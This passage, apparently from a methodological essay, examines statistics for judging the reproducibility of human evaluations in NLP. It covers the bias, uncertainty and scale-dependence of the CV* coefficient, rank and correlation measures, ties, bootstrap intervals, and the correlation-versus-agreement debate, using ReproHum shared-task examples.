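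Breunig shows, however, that the squared coefficient is too low when the distribution has a long upper tail, with skewness more than 1.5 times the coefficient of variation. An extra upward factor could then help by accident. Two studies are not enough to tell whether this applies, because two points always lie symmetrically around their mean.

A team that wants the best single estimate for normal data should use c4(n) and leave out the factor. A team that wants to compare its result with the shared tasks should report the standard CV*, because the overshoot is the same for every pair of studies and cancels out when pairs are compared. It does not cancel when a two-study value is compared with a three-study value. If the true spread is the same, CV* is on average about 4 per cent higher for two studies than for three. Hosking and Lapata's evaluation happens to fit this. The mean CV* over its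 four systems is 4.81 for the original and the first repeat, 5.05 for the original and the second, and 2.82 for the two repeats. The average of these is 4.23, compared with 4.11 for all three studies together. Belz and colleagues put two-way and three-way values in separate columns and warn that values from different sample sizes are not directly comparable.

### How uncertain the spread is

Correcting the bias makes CV* right on average over many sets of studies. It does nothing for the uncertainty of one value, which is far larger than any of the biases above. For normally distributed scores, (n − 1) × s² divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and this gives an exact 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation:

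| Studies | Lower limit | Upper limit | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 s | 32 s | 72 |
| 3 | 0.52 s | 6.3 s | 12 |
| 4 | 0.57 s | 3.7 s | 6.6 |
| 8 | 0.66 s | 2.0 s | 3.1 |

For the readability scores, s is 0.608, so the interval runs from 0.27 to 19.4 points. The scale spans four points, so the standard deviation of scores on it cannot exceed 2, and the upper limit adds nothing to what we would know without the repeat. The lower limit indicates that the spread between studies is unlikely to be less than about a quarter of a point.

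The third study narrows the interval considerably. For VAE's scores of 58, 57 and 57, the interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.3 to 3.6 points on a 200-point scale, or 0.2 to 2.3 per cent of the shifted mean. Even the upper limit is small, so we can fairly safely conclude that this score reproduces well if the normal assumption holds.

*Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results* gives a different interval, based on the t-distribution and symmetrical around s*. For the clarity ratings of a program that writes football reports, with scores of 5.64 and 6.30, s* is 0.583 and the interval runs from −2.75 to 3.92. The lower limit is impossible because a standard deviation cannot be negative. The upper limit is too low because the uncertainty is asymmetric. Two scores can easily fall close together by chance when the true spread is large, but they seldom fall far apart when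 it is small. Two nearly identical scores are therefore weaker evidence of good reproducibility than they seem. With two studies, there is an 8 per cent chance that s will be less than a tenth of the true standard deviation. With three, the chance is 1 per cent.

Averaging CV* over several systems does not solve this. The three readability scores fell by 0.86, 0.94 and 0.57 points in the repeat, probably because Braun's evaluators were stricter in general. The mean CV* of 25.85 therefore mostly reflects one change of evaluators rather than three independent measurements.

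The intervals also assume that every study is a random draw from one normal distribution. The neck ring's weights instead form two groups, which a single standard deviation describes poorly. Two weighings gave 92 grams, and the other five gave between 87.2 and 88.1 because museum staff had cleaned off dirt and corrosion in 1991. A repeat study that changes the interface or the kind of evaluator may shift scores in the same way, and two studies are too few to distinguish such a shift from ordinary variation.

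All of this also applies to comparisons between CV* values. Suppose two evaluations have the same true spread and mean, and each has one repeat. If the scores are normally distributed, one CV* will be at least twice the other in 59 per cent of cases. With two repeats each, this happens in 40 per cent of cases.

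## Single scores: reading the coefficient of variation

A CV* from two scores is uncertain, and even an exact value takes some care to read. It depends on where the scores lie on the scale as well as on how far apart they are. With one repeat, CV* is almost exactly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean. Dividing both the difference and the mean by the length of the scale leaves the result unchanged and separates the two influences:

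CV* ≈ 100 × (difference as a share of the scale) / (height of the mean on the scale)

The question-writing program's readability score fell by 0.86 on a scale four points long, or 21.5 per cent of the scale. The shifted mean of 3.28 is 82 per cent of the way up the scale, so the CV* is about 21.5 / 0.82, or 26. If the mean had been one quarter of the way up, the same fall would have given a CV* of about 86.

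People read CV* against fixed bands. Belz and colleagues call reproducibility good when CV* is up to about 10, medium between 10 and about 30, and poor above that. The same judgments can fall in different bands depending on how a team records them.

### Errors or correct definitions

August and colleagues reported the percentage of computer-written definitions that contained a factual error, but they could equally have reported the percentage without one. The table gives both versions for their three programs, counting a definition as wrong only if both evaluators found an error.

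| Program | With errors: original, repeat | CV* | Without errors: original, repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16%, 57% | 112.0 | 84%, 43% | 64.4 |
| GeDi | 33%, 51% | 42.7 | 67%, 49% | 30.9 |
| DExperts | 67%, 54% | 21.4 | 33%, 46% | 32.8 |
| Mean | | 58.7 | | 42.7 |

The two studies differ by 41, 18 and 13 points whether we count errors or correct definitions, and only the means change. SVM's error rate averages 36.5 per cent and its rate of correct definitions averages 63.5, so its CV* for errors is 63.5 / 36.5 = 1.74 times its CV* for correct definitions. The two values would agree only if the mean were 50. DExperts has the most reproducible score of the three when judged by errors, in the medium band, but falls in the poor band, slightly behind GeDi, when judged by correct definitions.

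The counting rule moves the result too. If one evaluator's "yes" is enough to make a definition wrong, the error rates are 38, 52 and 86 per cent in the original and 78 per cent for every program in the repeat. Belz and colleagues note that CV* improves under this rule, from a mean of 58.71 to 39.46. But the scores did not move any less. They moved by 40, 26 and 8 points, slightly more on average than before. CV* fell because the looser rule produces higher error rates, and it rises if one counts correct definitions instead:

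| | Both evaluators must find an error | One is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CV*, definitions with errors | 58.7 | 39.5 |
| Mean CV*, definitions without errors | 42.7 | 71.1 |
| Mean change in percentage points | 24.0 | 24.7 |

All four means are poor, but the CV* for a single program can range from good to poor. Under the looser rule, DExperts has a good CV* of 9.7 for errors (86 against 78 per cent) and a poor one of 44.3 for correct definitions (14 against 22 per cent).

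CV* for ranks also depends on whether we count first or second places. When Gu and colleagues' evaluators ranked two summaries as 1 or 2, a program's average rank minus 1 was the share of cases in which it came second. Across three studies, the two programs' CV* values for this share are 35.4 and 32.4. For the share of first places, they would be 21.7 and 26.9, which would move the evaluation from poor to medium. The effect can be larger with ratings. If the readability form had run from 1 for the best text to 5 for the worst, the program's CV* would have been 119 instead of 26.

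Nothing in the formula favours one version over the other. A team should compute CV* from the version the original paper printed, name that version, and print the scores next to it so that readers can calculate CV* for the other version.

### Counts near zero

The highest mean CV* in the shared tasks from 2023 to 2025 is 149.72, for Kasner and Dušek's (2022) evaluation of redundancy. They counted repeated information in 600 short texts, 100 from each of six systems. Klubička and Kelleher (2024), in *ReproHum #1018-09*, had two colleagues repeat the count on the same texts.

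| System | Original count | Repeat count | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | 79 | 156 | 65.3 |
| One-stage, filtered | 41 | 84 | 68.6 |
| Two-stage | 1 | 11 | 166.2 |
| Two-stage, filtered | 0 | 10 | 199.4 |
| Three-stage | 0 | 13 | 199.4 |
| Three-stage, filtered | 0 | 9 | 199.4 |

The original study found no redundancies for three of the six systems, so their CV* is 199.4, the maximum for two studies, however many the repeat found. The repeat found 77 more redundancies than the original for the one-stage system and 9 more for the filtered three-stage system, yet the filtered system's CV* is three times as high.

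The disagreement was real, because the new evaluators found more than twice as many redundancies in total. Kasner and Dušek had not defined redundancy, so Klubička and Kelleher supplied a definition, and their evaluators worked out their own rules for applying it. One remembered treating "fast food food" as a single repetition, since "fast food" was one unit and "food" another. Even so, the original and repeat counts matched for 469 of the 600 texts.

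Other summaries of the same annotations give very different values. Adding up the six counts before comparing them gives 121 against 283, a CV* of 80. The original evaluators found at least one redundancy in 92 texts and the new ones in 165, a CV* of 57. Counting the texts with no redundancy gives 508 against 435, a CV* of 15. Depending on the summary, one could describe this evaluation's reproducibility as medium or as the worst on record.

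An evaluation by Puduppully and Lapata, which two other teams repeated, suggests that counting does not in itself cause a high CV*. In each study, at least 131 evaluators entered how many facts in a text were supported and how many were contradicted, each on a scale from 0 to 20. Mean CV* was 11.88 for supported facts and 84.78 for contradicted ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that contradicted facts were rare, so their mean count was close to zero, although people may also find contradictions harder to spot.

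*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for judging data quality in medical AI, requires a meaningful zero, as NIST does, and adds that the mean should not be close to zero. Error counts have a meaningful zero, but their mean is often close to it, especially for good systems. Ratings have no meaningful zero. Percentages have a meaningful zero at both ends, since no errors and no correct answers are both real outcomes, so the coefficient of variation differs depending on whether the results are given as percent correct or percent wrong.

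Shifting a rating scale to start at 0 can change whether a result counts as reproducible. For clarity ratings of football reports on a scale from 1 to 7, Belz calculated in 2021 a CV* of 10.98 from the published scores and 13.19 after the shift. Only the first value is under the cut-off of 12 that Belz later proposed for good reproducibility.

### Where the bands come from

In the 2021 article, Belz wrote that typical values for language research would have to emerge over time, and noted that they vary widely between kinds of laboratory test. The coefficient of variation is typically under 10 per cent for enzyme tests, 20 to 50 per cent for tests on cells or living animals, and over 300 per cent for measurements of virus concentration. By 2024, Belz and Thomson judged that there were enough repeats of human evaluations to support the three bands, and the 2025 shared task used them unchanged.

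The QRA++ paper instead treats values below about 12 as good for human evaluations and below 1 as good for automatic metrics. Belz limits these figures to single systems, where both studies assess the same outputs and every listed property of the experiment is the same. Many repeats don't keep every property the same, if only because the number of evaluators changed.

The boundaries are loose in practice. Belz and colleagues describe the CV* values of 35.39 and 32.40 for Gu and colleagues' programs as medium. If one applies the limits strictly to the mean CV* of each of the 26 evaluations from 2023 to 2025, they divide as follows:

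| Band | Evaluations | Lowest and highest mean CV* |
|---|---|---|
| Good (up to 10) | 8 | 1.08 and 9.89 |
| Medium (10 to 30) | 13 | 10.46 and 29.86 |
| Poor (above 30) | 5 | 33.89 and 149.72 |

A cut-off of 12 would add two evaluations to the good group. Three of the eight good results come from a paper by Lin and colleagues, which had three criteria in the set.

The bands describe what repeats of human evaluations have produced so far. "Good" means close by the standards of this field, not necessarily close enough for a particular purpose. Castro Ferreira and colleagues (2018) had people rate the clarity of texts from 1 to 7. In the original evaluation, one version of their program led another by 5.26 to 4.97. In the repeat, both scored 4.97. The CV* values for the two versions are 7.03 and 0.00, both good, even though the lead disappeared. A fall of 0.3 points matters a lot if systems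 are 0.3 points apart and very little if they are 2 points apart, but CV* doesn't account for that gap.

### Averages and unequal numbers of studies

The values in the table above are averages over systems, and some are far from the value for any single system. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) had people rank three explanations of a fact-check by how well they covered the claim. The mean CV* over three studies is 28.16, in the medium band, but the values for the three explanations are 59.58, 14.25 and 10.64. In Reif and colleagues' evaluation, one program fell from 90.29 out of 100, the highest score in the original, to 45.81, the lowest in the repeat. The mean CV* is 29.86, but would be 22.8 without that program. CV* also doesn't show whether a score rose or fell, so the average can be the same whether every score fell or some rose and others fell.

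Of the 26 evaluations, 18 have two repeats and eight have one. The small bias in the formula explains only a little of the difficulty in comparing scores between these groups. The highest possible CV* is 199.4 with one repeat and about 212 with two, but a second repeat usually lowers extreme values. For example, if a system had no redundancies in the original and 10 in the repeat, CV* would be 199.4. If a second repeat also found 10, CV* would fall to 106, even though the new result matches the first repeat, not the original.

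A second repeat can also move an evaluation into a different band. Liu and colleagues (2021) compared the fluency of texts from one program with texts from four others. CV* is 34.55 for the original and the first repeat, 14.58 for the original and the second, and 21.99 for all three studies. This evaluation would have counted as poor after the first repeat and now counts as medium. The table lists the readability evaluation by Yao and colleagues with Braun's repeat, which gives a mean of 25.85. A team at the University of Bucharest had repeated it a year earlier, and Belz and Thomson report a mean of 4.79 for that repeat. With all three studies the mean would be about 17.

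### Do the reported patterns survive?

Belz and colleagues report that evaluations with more evaluators tend to have a lower CV*, meaning better reproducibility. Of the evaluations with seven or more evaluators, all but the one on contradicted facts have a CV* under 23. They also find that relative quality estimation is more reproducible than direct rating, with an average CV* of 16.35 against 23.06.

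The second finding is fragile even before considering the scale. Two evaluations, August and colleagues' ratings of factual truth and Feng and colleagues' ratings of the informativeness of meeting summaries, raise the average for direct rating. Without them it is 14.5, below the average for relative estimation. The median is also lower for direct rating (18.2) than for relative estimation (20.5).

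The same change gives a larger CV* when the scores are lower on the scale. Best-worst scores that run from −100 to 100 average about 0 across systems, because one system's win is another's loss. This average is halfway up the scale, so CV* is roughly twice the change as a share of the scale. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, people could prefer either program or call a tie. The percentages for the three answers add up to 100, so they average 33 per cent, and CV* is about three times the change. Direct ratings of good systems often lie near the top of the scale, where CV* is only slightly larger than the change.

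A simple cross-check leaves out the mean and divides the difference between the scores by the length of the scale. For 14 of the 26 evaluations, the shared-task reports give the systems' scores on a scale with a minimum and a maximum. The next table averages the results over the systems. It always compares the original with the first repeat, so every value is based on two studies.

| Evaluation | Evaluators in the repeat | Method | Mean CV* | Mean difference, % of scale |
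|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai, informativeness | 7 | Relative | 1.08 | 0.5 |
| Hosking, meaning | 180 | Relative | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| Castro Ferreira, clarity | 60 | Direct | 3.44 | 2.3 |
| Hosking and Lapata, meaning | 120 | Relative | 4.81 | 1.8 |
| Shardlow and Nawaz, ease of reading | 40 | Relative | 5.95 | 2.3 |
| Gabriel, acceptability | 42 | Direct | 10.46 | 7.4 |
| Atanasova, coverage | 3 | Relative | 18.49 | 6.7 |
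| August, fluency | 2 | Direct | 20.50 | 14.1 |
| Yao, readability | 5 | Direct | 25.85 | 19.8 |
| Reif, meaning | 6 | Direct | 29.86 | 21.2 |
| Liu, fluency | 96 | Relative | 34.55 | 11.0 |
| Gu, overall quality | 4 | Relative | 43.46 | 17.5 |
| Feng, informativeness | 4 | Direct | 52.07 | 25.4 |
| August, factual truth | 2 | Direct | 58.71 | 24.0 |

The same evaluations reproduced best on both measures. The measures differ most for Liu's, which has a worse CV* than Reif's although its scores moved about half as far. Belz and colleagues give factual truth as an example of their finding that mentally demanding judgments reproduce worse. Its CV* is more than double that of readability, but as a share of the scale the differences are 24.0 per cent for factual truth and 19.8 per cent for readability, so most of the contrast in CV* comes from the low error rates in the original study.

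The two reported patterns hold up better. Averaging the last column by method and by number of evaluators gives:

| | Seven or more evaluators | Six or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | 3.4% (5 evaluations) | 12.1% (2) |
| Direct | 4.9% (2) | 20.9% (5) |

Scores moved much less in the evaluations with more people, whichever method they used. This is expected, because one strict evaluator out of two can shift an average far more than one out of 60. Scores from relative estimation also moved less than direct ratings, but mostly in small evaluations. Relative estimation has a built-in advantage, because a stricter group of evaluators can lower every direct rating but cannot lower every system's score in a comparison. Large evaluations in this set are also mostly relative and small ones mostly direct, so part of the gap between 16.35 and 23.06 probably reflects the number of evaluators.

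The evidence for both patterns is weak. Two of the four cells contain only two evaluations, and people who had already seen the results chose the dividing line of seven. The 12 evaluations missing from the table weaken the patterns further. Lin and colleagues' evaluations of three criteria used direct rating with three evaluators in each study and have CV* values below 10, while Puduppully and Lapata's three comparisons of whole texts used over 200 evaluators and have values between 20 and 23.

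The share of the scale also has weaknesses. A count with no upper limit has no scale length, so a team has to convert it first, for instance into the percentage of texts with at least one error. The length of a rating scale is a convention, and adding a bottom option that nobody uses makes every difference look smaller. The measure can also understate changes in rare errors. If a program's error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the difference is only 2 per cent of the scale, but users will meet three times as many errors. CV* is about 100 here and shows the increase more clearly. For ratings and for percentages near the middle of the scale, the difference in points is usually easier to interpret.

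## Sets of scores: correlation and the order of systems

CV* and the difference in points describe one system at a time. Someone choosing between systems wants to know whether the one that scored higher in the original evaluation also scores higher in the repeat. Answering that requires measures that use all the scores for a criterion together. Belz lists five: Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ, Kendall's W, and P, the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both evaluations.

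### The five measures by hand

August and colleagues' evaluation of scientific definitions is a small example. When both evaluators had to find an error for it to count, SVM, GeDi and DExperts had error rates of 16, 33 and 67 per cent in the original evaluation and 57, 51 and 54 per cent in the repeat.

Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If x is a system's original score and y its repeat score, with means x̄ and ȳ:

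r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The original scores lie −22.7, −5.7 and 28.3 points from their mean, and the repeat scores lie 3, −3 and 0 points from theirs. The products of the paired deviations add up to −51, the denominator is 155.8, and r is −0.33.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. Ranked from lowest to highest error rate, the systems are 1, 2, 3 in the original and 3, 1, 2 in the repeat. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)), where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and k is the number of systems. The ranks differ by 2, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

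Kendall's τ compares pairs of systems. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the three pairs here, only GeDi and DExperts keep their order, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. P is the proportion of pairs in the same order, which is 1/3.

Kendall's W adds up each system's ranks over all the studies and measures how far the totals spread. With m studies, k systems, and S as the sum of squared distances of the totals from their mean, W = 12S / (m²(k³ − k)). The totals here are 4, 3 and 5, so S is 2 and W is 24/96 = 0.25.

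| Measure | Range | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| r | −1 to 1 | A shift of all scores by the same amount; a stretching or squeezing of the gaps between them |
| ρ | −1 to 1 | The same, and the sizes of the gaps |
| τ | −1 to 1 | The same as ρ, and how many places apart two swapped systems were |
| W | 0 to 1 | The same as ρ |
| P | 0 to 1 | The same as τ, and whether a mismatch was a reversal or a tie |

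Two of these measures can be calculated from two of the others. Without ties, every pair of systems is either in the same order in both studies or reversed, so τ = 2P − 1, and a P of 0.5 means a τ of 0. For two studies, W = (1 + ρ)/2, so a W of 0.5 means no rank correlation, although it looks like a middling score.

For m studies, the mean ρ over all pairs of studies is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is zero when W is 1/m. Belz reports W for two groups of four automatic evaluations of eleven essay-grading programs. W is 0.71 for the group in which all four evaluations used the same test data and random seed, and 0.51 for the group in which they did not. These values correspond to a mean ρ of about 0.62 and 0.35. With only two studies, a W of 0.51 would correspond to a ρ of 0.02.

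How to interpret P also depends on the number of studies. For three or more, Belz averages P over all pairs of studies. If there are no ties, at least two of any three studies must agree on which of two systems is better, so P cannot fall below 1/3 with three studies, whereas it can with two.

### A shift that correlation cannot detect

Suppose the three programs that summarise council minutes score 4.3, 4.1 and 3.2 for fluency, and a stricter group of evaluators gives them 3.3, 3.1 and 2.2. All five measures equal 1, even though every score is one point lower. Something similar happens in real repeats, including the readability ratings of Yao and colleagues' program, where r is 0.99. Li, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0033-3*, repeated a fluency evaluation by August and colleagues and found lower scores but comparable relative results.

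Bland and Altman (1986) describe this problem in medicine in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. In their example, 17 people blow into two meters that measure how fast they can breathe out. The correlation between the meters is 0.94, yet their readings differ by up to 80 litres a minute, when most readings are between 400 and 650. Bland and Altman replace r with the mean difference, which shows any shift, and the limits of agreement, which lie two standard deviations of the differences on either side of the mean difference. For the meters, the limits are −80 and 76 litres a minute. Whether such a gap matters is a question of judgment, and they advise deciding this before collecting the data.

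Lin's concordance correlation coefficient puts the shift into a single number:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

It equals 1 only when every system gets the same score twice. It is 0.31 for the fluency scores that all dropped by one point and 0.36 for Yao and colleagues' readability scores.

The concordance coefficient and r both rise when the systems differ more from one another, even if the scores agree no better. When Bland and Altman split their sample, r is 0.88 among people with readings below 500 and 0.90 among the rest. Both values are lower than r for the whole sample, although the meters agree no worse in either group. Adding one very poor baseline to an evaluation can raise r in the same way. The mean difference and the limits of agreement do not improve just because the scores cover a wider range, so they are better for judging how far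 scores moved.

### How little a few systems can tell

Barring ties, two systems can only give a correlation of 1 or −1. With three systems, a random order has a one in six chance of matching the original order, so even a perfect match is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The next table gives the chance results for other small sets. The last two columns assume independent, normally distributed scores, and the critical value is for a two-sided test.

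| Systems | Pairs | Chance of exactly the same order | Chance of r above 0.9 | r needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 50% | none |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 6 | 14% | 0.997 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 24 | 5% | 0.950 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 120 | 1.9% | 0.878 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 in 720 | 0.7% | 0.811 |

If two sets of scores for three systems are unrelated, their correlation r is most likely to be near 1 or −1. With four systems, every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. An r of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence with three systems and fairly strong evidence with six. Agreement across several repeats is stronger evidence. For example, both repeats of August and colleagues' fluency evaluation ranked the three programs in the original order, which would happen by chance one time in 36.

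However, a significant correlation is weak evidence that a result has been reproduced, because two evaluations of the same outputs on the same criterion should be related. Bland and Altman call the test irrelevant to agreement for this reason. Here, the test shows how little a high r from three systems rules out.

Gu and colleagues' evaluation of summaries is an example with two systems, their own program MemSum and an older one, NeuSum. Each program picked seven sentences from each of 63 medical articles. Evaluators gave the better summary rank 1, so a lower average rank is better.

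| | MemSum | NeuSum | Lead of MemSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.38 | 1.57 | 0.19 |
| Mille and Lorandi's repeat | 1.27 | 1.33 | 0.06 |
| Junker's repeat | 1.49 | 1.46 | −0.03 |

Mille and Lorandi (2025) reproduced the original order of the systems in *ReproHum #0729-04*, but Junker (2025), in a second report titled *ReproHum #0729-04*, did not. Every correlation with the original is therefore 1 for the first repeat and −1 for the second, even though the second repeat's systems' scores differ by only 0.03. P over the three studies is 1/3, the minimum.

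None of the three studies found a significant difference between the programs. The p-value in the original was 0.12. In Mille and Lorandi's repeat, the four evaluators split two against two on 25 of the 63 articles, and Fleiss's kappa among them was 0.02. Junker found that the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences in more than half of the cases. The original paper also describes a button that let evaluators skip a pair they could not decide on, but the published interface lacked it, so the new evaluators had to choose every time.

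If the programs were equally good, each study would be equally likely to favour either one. Half of the time, one repeat would confirm the original result and the other would contradict it. Both would confirm it a quarter of the time, and both would contradict it a quarter of the time. The split that occurred is the most likely result for equal programs, but it is also common when there is a modest real difference. If MemSum would win 70 per cent of such studies, the repeats would split 42 per cent of the time. Neither the evaluation nor any correlation calculated from it can show which case holds.

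### One system out of six

Reif and colleagues' evaluation compared six ways of rewriting 50 sentences to sound more positive. Evaluators rated from 0 to 100 how well each rewritten sentence kept its meaning. Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025), in *ReproHum #0669-08*, repeated it with crowdworkers. Belz and colleagues give these scores:

| System | Original | Rank | Repeat | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
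| Paraphrase | 90.29 | 1 | 45.81 | 6 |
| Unsupervised translation | 86.76 | 2 | 73.32 | 2 |
| Augmented zero-shot | 86.47 | 3 | 65.10 | 4 |
| Dual RL | 85.29 | 4.5 | 68.24 | 3 |
| Human writers | 85.29 | 4.5 | 74.81 | 1 |
| Zero-shot | 69.71 | 6 | 49.44 | 5 |

Across all six, r is 0.32, ρ is −0.20, and 6 of the 15 pairs are in the same order. Paraphrase, a language model told only to paraphrase the sentence, went from best to worst and so reversed its order with all five other systems. Recalculating without single systems shows how much depends on them:

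| Systems included | r | ρ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.32 | −0.20 | 6 of 15 |
| Without Paraphrase | 0.91 | 0.41 | 6 of 10 |
| Without Zero-shot | −0.91 | −0.62 | 2 of 10 |
| Without both | −0.18 | −0.21 | 2 of 6 |

The r of 0.91 without Paraphrase is weak evidence that the repeat was otherwise excellent, because it depends on Zero-shot, which scored far below the rest in both studies and stretches the range. The other four systems lie within 1.5 points of each other in the original, and their scores there have no positive correlation with their scores in the repeat. A single outlying system affects the ranks less than it affects r, since a rank can be only so far from the others.

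Recomputing r without one system shows how fragile r is, but it doesn't justify excluding that system, because the fall of the best-rated system is one of the repeat's main findings. A confidence interval also shows how uncertain r is: for an r of 0.32 from six systems, the standard method, Fisher's transformation, gives a 95% interval from −0.66 to 0.90. The method doesn't work for three systems, because it divides by the square root of the number of systems minus three, which is then zero. Onderková and colleagues found that neither coefficient differed significantly from zero, but with six systems this was likely even if the two studies were moderately related.

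Every score fell, by 21 points on average, but none of these coefficients reflects this most obvious change. Bland and Altman's limits, calculated over the six systems, run from a fall of 45 points to a rise of 3, and Lin's coefficient is 0.08. Onderková and colleagues also ran a Wilcoxon test on the paired scores, which gave p = 0.031. This is the smallest value the two-sided test can give for six pairs, and it occurs only when all six change in the same direction. Onderková and colleagues suspect that the missing calibration session explains much of the difference. The original researchers had discussed ten practice examples with their professional evaluators, which the repeat team could not do with crowdworkers.

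### Ties and near-ties

The original scores for Dual RL and the human writers may be equal only because they come from a bar chart, where the scores of the four middle-ranked systems fall within five pixels of each other. The tie still affects P, because Belz counts a pair of systems as a match only if the difference between their scores has the same sign in both studies, so a tie in only one study is a mismatch. If the human writers were slightly ahead in the original, P would be 7 of 15.

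Ties also break the relation τ = 2P − 1. The common version of τ, τ-b, leaves pairs tied in either study out of the numerator and reduces the denominator to compensate. For Reif and colleagues' evaluation, τ-b is −0.14, while 2P − 1 is −0.20. The difference is much larger for the acceptability ratings that Gabriel and colleagues collected for three systems. Belz reports a P of 0.67, which would imply a τ of 0.33, but the reported τ is 0.82. With three systems, τ can take that value only if one study gave two systems the same score. The pair counted as a failure in P was therefore tied in one study rather than reversed.

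Correlation is undefined when all the scores in one study are equal. In the repeat of August and colleagues' study, every program had an error rate of 78 per cent under the looser rule, which counts a definition as wrong if at least one evaluator answers "yes". Because the repeat scores have no spread, the formulas for r, ρ and τ-b all divide by zero. Belz and colleagues leave the correlations undefined and report a P of 0 out of 3. A complete reversal of the order would also give a P of 0, although it would be much stronger evidence against the original. Reporting the numbers of pairs in the same order, reversed and tied would distinguish the two cases. These numbers are 0, 0 and 3 for August and colleagues' definitions and 6, 8 and 1 for Reif and colleagues' sentences.

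Near-ties cause more trouble than exact ties because the formulas have no term for them. Suppose that two studies each measure the difference between two systems, with a normally distributed error of the same size. If the true difference is zero, the studies agree on the order half of the time. If it equals one standard error, they agree 73 per cent of the time, and if it equals two, 96 per cent. Pairs of systems with close scores push P towards 0.5 however carefully the repeat team works.

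In Onderková and colleagues' repeat, the 95 per cent confidence interval for each system's mean extends five to seven points on either side. If the original scores were about as uncertain, gaps of one or two points between its middle systems are very weak evidence of their true order. Comparing the systems sentence by sentence would be somewhat more precise, because they all rewrote the same sentences. Pairs with larger gaps in the original did keep their order more often. Zero-shot was at least 15 points behind every other system, and four of those five pairs kept their order. The remaining ten pairs were at most five points apart, and only two kept theirs. A team can fix a minimum gap in advance and report P separately for the pairs that exceed it. If it chose the gap after seeing the results, it could pick one that raises P.

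### Intervals from resampling

A team with the individual ratings can estimate how much of a correlation or a ranking is noise by resampling, also known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw items at random, as many as the evaluation had, allowing repeats. Keep all the systems' outputs for an item together. If both studies used the same items, use the same draw for both.
2. Draw evaluators in the same way, separately for each study, and take each one with all of their ratings of the drawn items.
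3. Recalculate every system's mean in each study, then r, ρ and P.
4. Do this several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the values form the interval.

Resampling only the items treats the evaluators as fixed, although a change of evaluators is usually the main difference between the two studies. Resampling the evaluators works badly when there are few of them. With two evaluators, for example, half of the resamples contain the same person twice.

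The interval for a correlation also needs careful reading, because each draw adds noise to scores that already contain some. The recalculated correlations therefore tend to be lower than the observed one, and a P of 1 can only fall. It is often more useful to calculate, for each pair of systems in each study, the share of draws in which the first system ranks higher. If that share is near 50 per cent, the order of the pair means little.

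Resampling accounts for chance differences in who rated and what they rated. It does not account for anything that affects a whole study, such as a missing calibration session, and it cannot show how a correlation would change with other systems. It also needs individual ratings from both studies. If the original paper gives only a bar chart, as Reif and colleagues' does, a team can resample only the repeat, and the interval will be too narrow. In a review of 257 papers, *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) lists unstable rankings among the recurring concerns and analysis of ranking stability among the remedies.

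### Correlation or agreement

Bland and Altman's case against correlation assumes that both instruments should give the same reading. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, dispute that assumption for judgments of language. They surveyed 135 papers on text generation that included human evaluations. Only 24 reported how well the evaluators agreed, and most of the values were under 0.67, the level below which a common rule advises discarding the data. Amidei and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement is legitimate, because people differ in background and in how strictly they judge, and a criterion such as fluency has no correct answer. In their view, evaluators need only be consistent relative to each other, so that one person's ratings predict another's, and correlation measures this consistency.

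Their clearest example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts rated from 1 to 4. Fleiss's kappa is 0.52, too low by the usual rule, but the correlation is 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second systematically gave higher ratings than the first, and the third higher than the second. Throwing out these ratings would lose consistent information about which descriptions are better.

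The opposing view goes back to Krippendorff, whom Amidei and colleagues quote. Correlation measures how well Y = a + bX describes two sets of ratings, while reliability requires Y = X. On this view, a constant difference between evaluators is an error like any other, because the coefficient does not show whether an evaluator was strict or understood the criterion differently.

The choice of coefficient also makes the argument look stronger. Amidei and colleagues use Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which is the number of same-order pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the sum of the two. It leaves out ties, and ratings of single texts on short scales are mostly ties. Suppose two people mark ten texts as fluent or not. The first accepts nine, and the second accepts five of those nine and rejects the rest. They agree on six texts, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.05, close to chance. Of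 the 45 pairs of texts, 40 are tied for at least one person and the other five are in the same order, so gamma is 1. Pearson's r for the same answers is 0.33. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other coefficients, and chose it because it suits data with many ties. Other rank correlations also have trouble with ties. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, accept that legitimate variation unduly lowers agreement coefficients, but note that researchers widely debate how well ρ and τ handle a large share of ties. System means seldom tie, so the problem mainly affects correlations between ratings of individual texts.

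Consistent differences in strictness are harmless only if each evaluator rates every system equally often. If a strict evaluator rates more outputs from one system than from the others, that system's mean score falls, even when the evaluators' scores are highly correlated. Reif and colleagues avoided this by showing all six rewritings of a sentence to the same person on one page.

Amidei and colleagues recommended using both kinds of coefficient together for evaluators within one study, but their argument applies to repeat evaluations only for some conclusions. If the original paper concluded that one program writes more readable questions than another, a stricter second group of evaluators does not undermine that conclusion, and correlation or P is the right kind of measure. If the paper reported that 16 per cent of a program's definitions contain errors, a reader deciding whether to publish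 those definitions needs the percentage itself to be reproducible. A repeat that finds 57 per cent contradicts the original result, whatever the other programs scored.

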